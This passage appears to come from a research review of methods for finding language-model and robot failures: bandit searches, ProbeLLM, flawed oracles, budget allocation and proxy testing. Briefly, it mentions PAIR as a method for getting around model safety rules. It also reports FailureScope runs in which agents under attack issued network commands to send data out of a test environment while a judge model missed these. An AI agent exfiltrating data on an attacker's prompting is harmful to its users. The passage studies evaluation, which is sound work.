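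UUB's opening round, with one query per region, would take about 3,000 queries here. Xu and colleagues instead used an ε-greedy bandit, which sometimes tries a new topic and otherwise returns to the hardest one found so far, up to a limit. After 4,500 queries, 6% of an exhaustive test, the ten topics it selected were almost as hard as the ten hardest overall. Random sampling did much worse. For a budget of about $104, Xu and colleagues report an average topic difficulty of 19.7 for the bandit and 16.3 for random sampling. Random sampling reached only 18.2 with a hundred times the budget, though they estimated the results for large budgets from simulated topics.

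The five hardest topics all came from law: prison versus jail, leasehold estates, reversions, removal jurisdiction and victim impact statements. Bansal and Weld objected to this kind of concentration in bandits. Yet estimating a topic's difficulty from other topics with similar keywords did not improve the search. Shared keywords were apparently a poor guide to the subject that the hardest topics had in common.

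### ProbeLLM

*ProbeLLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has no fixed list of arms. It grows trees of test questions, in which each new question extends an earlier one:

1. Start with benchmark questions that the target model gets wrong.
2. Choose between a broad search for new topics and a local search around earlier questions. An upper-confidence-bound rule makes the choice from the failure rates so far.
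3. Apply the same rule within the chosen tree to pick a question to extend.
4. Have a generator model write a new question and a reference answer, with the help of web searches and Python. In a broad search, the generator sees examples of the topics already covered and has to pick a different one. In a local search, it changes details of the chosen question, such as a name.
5. Put the question to the target model, have a judge model compare the answer with the reference, and update the failure rates.

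After the search, a language model describes what went wrong in each failure. A clustering algorithm then groups the failures by both question and description, so two questions on the same subject can end up in different groups if the target model erred in different ways. Another model summarises each group from typical failures and from borderline failures paired with similar questions that the target answered correctly. These pairs help avoid the problem that Plumb and colleagues described with groups that contain only errors.

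The stated goal limits the credit for each group, or failure mode. If the search finds n_k failures of mode k and the cap is m, a possible score is

U = Σ_k min(n_k, m).

With a cap of 5 per mode, thirty failures of one mode earn 5 points, while six failures in each of five modes earn 25. Unlike the coverage utility, this score gives full credit for repeated failures that confirm a weakness, up to the cap.

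The search does not calculate this score, which the paper describes as difficult to optimise directly. The selection rule gives one point for every failure, even if many of the same kind have already been found, and failures are grouped only after the search has finished. Variety therefore depends on how often the rule chooses the broad search and how well the generator follows the instruction to change the topic.

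*ProbeLLM*'s theoretical analysis also assumes that errors cluster, so that every failure has a neighbourhood in which new questions fail with probability at least p. It counts a failure mode as identified once one of n variants also fails, which means two failures are enough. The probability that at least one variant fails is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 67% for p = 0.2 and five variants.

### Error rates and failure groups

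The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator. Across the five benchmarks that supplied the starting questions, the target got 71 to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38 to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier method. AutoDetect summarises a model's failures as topics and writes three harder questions on each, for up to three rounds.

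ProbeLLM also produced more failure groups than the benchmarks. The table gives the number of groups and, in brackets, the approximate number of failures in them, calculated from the average group size.

| Target model | Existing benchmarks | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (241) | 19 (239) |
| Ministral-14B | 6 (150) | 18 (191) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (228) | 11 (149) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (121) | 10 (108) |

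The difference in the number of groups may partly reflect how the questions were produced. ProbeLLM's local search produces close variants of the same question, which almost automatically form a tight group. A benchmark of unrelated questions has few such variants. The difference does not come simply from having more failures to group, since the totals are similar for two of the models and ProbeLLM's is lower for Claude.

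The same doubt applies to a test of novelty, in which the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks, then clustered them. Few groups contained both kinds. ProbeLLM may have found new weaknesses, or its generated questions may just differ in style from those in the benchmarks. The clustering also left 32 to 51% of ProbeLLM's failures outside any group, depending on the target.

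A high error rate does not prove that a search is good, because a generator can raise it by writing harder questions. Even with the same search rule, the error rate depended strongly on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama-3.3-70B did. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 32% and 46%. Llama's questions might have been harder, or more of its reference answers might have been wrong.

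A fair test of the bandit would compare it with a baseline that uses the same generator, tools and instructions but chooses at random between broad and local search and among the questions to extend. *ProbeLLM*'s main experiments do not include this baseline. They use AutoDetect and PAIR, a method for getting around a model's safety rules, and both write their questions differently. An analysis of the search found no consistent relation between the share of broad searches and the error rate. This is not evidence against the bandit's rule, which adapts the share to each model, but it does not show that adapting the share helps.

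Comparisons between target models are easier to interpret. In one series of tests, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. The method can therefore detect large differences in ability, although the percentages are meaningful only in relation to the generator used.

### Programs and models as oracles

Five raters checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judgements. They always agreed with the judge model on whether an answer matched the reference, but they rated the reference answer correct only 93.6% of the time. This hardly matters for a target that fails on 80% of the questions. But if the same share of references were wrong for GPT-5.2, which has an error rate of 29%, they could account for up to 6.4 of the 29 points, or more than a fifth of its apparent failures.

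A bandit can make such mistakes more common because it samples more from areas where failures seem frequent. If a generator often writes wrong references about some subject, the failure rate there appears high, so the bandit selects more questions about it. Xu and colleagues observed a similar effect when they guided their search by MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, the difficulty of the chosen topics rose from 17.3 to 19.9 according to MetricX, but fell from 6.5 to 5.6 according to a language-model judge. The search had found texts that scored badly on MetricX for reasons specific to that metric. When the search used the average of the two measures, the chosen topics became more difficult according to both.

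Judge models can also be wrong about what a model has done. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) examined 630 runs in which an AI agent worked through a developer's task whose last step tried to send data out of a test environment. For one family of attacks, a judge model reported success in 73 to 100% of runs, depending on the agent. The environment recorded no network command in any of these runs, because the agents had only described or written the script. In another family, Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued network commands in 9 of 30 runs, but the judge reported no successful attacks. A search that relied on this judge would have concentrated on harmless runs and missed real failures.

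Where possible, executing the action gives a better label. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repair software, where the oracle is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. But a program that checks answers can also apply too crude a rule. One common method of scoring factual questions accepts an answer only if it matches the reference text exactly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), such a program rejected "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell". Correcting mistakes of this sort, along with an outdated or wrong reference, raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet.

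### Dividing a small budget among groups

With any oracle, a search must make its first queries before there is evidence of which groups are weak. Saban compared ways of choosing these queries on 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. Saban's method groups the tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which of 18 models fail each task, then uses a small sample to estimate the clusters' order from a model's weakest to its strongest. Kendall's τ measures how well the estimated order matches the true one. It is 1 if the two are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

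Proportional allocation gives larger clusters more of the sample, while uniform allocation treats all clusters alike. The scores were as follows.

| Tasks sampled | Proportional | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The zeros occur because Saban requires at least three tasks from a cluster before estimating its failure rate, and 25 tasks spread evenly over 25 clusters provide only one each. The high scores at small budgets also need caution, because ten tasks can supply three each to at most three clusters. If the score leaves out the others, 0.94 describes the order of at most three clusters. These figures also come from clusters that Saban built using the tested model's own results, which a tester would not have for a new model.

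Saban's main experiment removed that advantage by rebuilding the clusters without the tested model. With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster scored 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random sampling. The two were almost equal with 25 tasks (0.33 and 0.31) and with 500 (0.82 and 0.80). However, a search for errors needs to find only a few bad regions, not a complete ranking, so we cannot tell from these scores which allocation would find more errors.

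Muse and colleagues start with more information because they test a new version of a system whose old version they have already tested. They use the old results to form the kind of groups a bandit needs, in which the tasks mostly succeed or mostly fail. After running a few tasks from each group on the new version, their method ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them than the old one. It beat random ranking on every dataset and at every budget they tried.

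*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, the study of customer-service agents described earlier, shows that the apparent size of a gain depends on the goal. With 50 trials, its best method earned 3.5 times as many points as uniform allocation. The costs and failures per dollar in the paper imply that about 44 of the method's 50 trials failed, compared with about 22 under uniform allocation. The search roughly doubled the number of failures, and the rest of the gain came from choosing scenarios where a failure earns more points. The points for a failure depend only on the scenario's description, such as whether it involves an irreversible action, so a tester can select the serious scenarios without using any trial results.

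The bandit helped by avoiding scenarios that never produced failures. These 24 of the 70 scenarios received 34% of the trials under uniform allocation, but only 3% under the best method. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 of the 824 recorded trials, random sampling earned 82% of the points available to an all-knowing policy, and the adaptive methods earned nearly all of them.

### A cheap proxy for expensive tests

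A robot or a driving system can take so long to test that only a few trials are possible, as with human labellers, but a faster approximation is often available. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the system being tested the target and the approximation the proxy. For driving software, the target test is a simulation in which the software's decisions move the car, and the proxy replays a recorded drive. A failure is a scenario whose danger score exceeds a chosen threshold.

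Their method works in batches:

1. Test some random scenarios on the target and train a neural network to predict the danger score.
2. Give each untested scenario a novelty score, which is high if the scenario is far from all tested ones or lies between two groups of them. Keep the scenarios with the highest scores.
3. Estimate the risk of each remaining scenario and drop those below the threshold.
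4. Divide the rest into clusters, one for each test in the batch, and test the scenario nearest the centre of each.
5. Retrain the network and repeat.

The risk estimate in step 3 combines the network's predictions with proxy results from similar scenarios:

risk = average of (ŷ − βs) over n scenarios + β × average of s over k further scenarios.

Here ŷ is the network's prediction and s is the proxy's result. Suppose ten nearby scenarios have an average prediction of 0.6 and an average proxy result of 0.5. Another 90 proxy runs average 0.4, which suggests the first ten were unusually dangerous. With β = 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

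The factor β depends on how closely the proxy follows the network's predictions. If their correlation is ρ, the proxy reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 2% for 0.15. The adjustment also cannot correct the network's errors about the target, because ŷ is a prediction, not a test result.

### More failures or more varied failures

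Parashar and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method on KITTI, a set of street scenes whose virtual copy serves as the proxy. A failure here is a scene in which a perception system detects vehicles poorly. Their coverage score is the average distance between the failures found, which differs from Bansal and Weld's coverage utility.

| Version | Share of tests that found a failure | Coverage score |
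|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| No clustering within batches | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| No novelty score | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Neither clustering nor novelty score | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Novelty score alone | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| No proxy, same number of samples | 0.14 | 0.79 |

Adding clustering and a novelty score to diversify the search reduced the number of failures it found by a quarter and raised the coverage score by 63%. That reduction is within the range that Nguyen and Garnett found. Clustering alone raised coverage from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowered the failure share by only 0.02. Adding the novelty score raised coverage by a further 0.18 but lowered the failure share by another 0.06.

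Exploration alone had the highest coverage score but found the fewest failures. The score is an average distance, so two failures at opposite ends of the range score higher than twenty spread evenly between them. The coverage utility avoids this problem because it is monotone. The KITTI comparison also did not include random sampling, so it does not show whether exploration alone, with a failure share of 0.11, did better than chance. Severe failures made up only 1 to 3% of the tests in every version, too few to rank the versions.

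Searching for varied failures did not always reduce the number found. In a test with a robot arm grasping a can, a version without the novelty score did about as well as random sampling. Each attempt either succeeded or failed, with no intermediate result to guide the network, and the search depended on the few failures in its initial random tests. On the driving task, the version without the novelty score kept returning to similar failures and found fewer in total than the full method. Exploration therefore helps even a user who only wants a high count, if the search would otherwise stay near the first failures it finds.

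According to the abstract, the method finds up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines. On nuPlan, the driving task, about 32% of the full method's tests found a failure, compared with 23% for random sampling, or 1.4 times as many. None of the paper's tables shows a twofold gain over random sampling. On a walking robot with only 30 tests per run, the share of tests that found a failure was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for BAMS, an earlier method that also uses a proxy. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, where the share was 0.2 for the full method and zero for BAMS, but these figures are averages of only two runs.

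The gain on nuPlan did not come from the proxy. Without it, the method found slightly more failures, 35% instead of 32%, with a coverage score of 0.95 instead of 0.98. The proxy provided little information because its correlation with the network was only about 0.15 in the dangerous scenarios. On KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, the proxy raised the failure share from 14% to 24%. A tester can measure this correlation after the first few batches and decide whether to keep running the proxy.

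### Confident errors of language models

None of these searches keeps only high-confidence failures, so a high error rate in ProbeLLM could come largely from known unknowns, questions on which the target model would have reported doubt if asked. Zhang and colleagues' active slice discovery also leaves confidence out of its goal, which is to find members of a group.

Two studies from 2026 measure confident errors using labelled answers, but do not search for them under a query budget. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* offers diagnostics for high-confidence errors and recommends them for labelled audits and human review. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* includes a small audit of biographies written by a model. Of the 88 claims the audit could settle, five were false. The model's average confidence was 83% in the false claims and 92% in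 the true ones, and one false claim had a confidence of at least 90%. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a random audit may find few confident errors when a model is usually right.

ProbeLLM's search could be adapted to find confident errors by asking the target model for its confidence and counting a failure only when that confidence is above a threshold. Mistakes by the oracle would then matter more. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a confident correct answer with a wrong label looks exactly like overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 confident answers, and the oracle wrongly rejects 4% of the correct ones. The oracle would report about nine errors, of which nearly four would be false alarms. A person could recheck those nine answers instead of all 100, so even an imperfect automatic oracle would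 save most of the human labeling.
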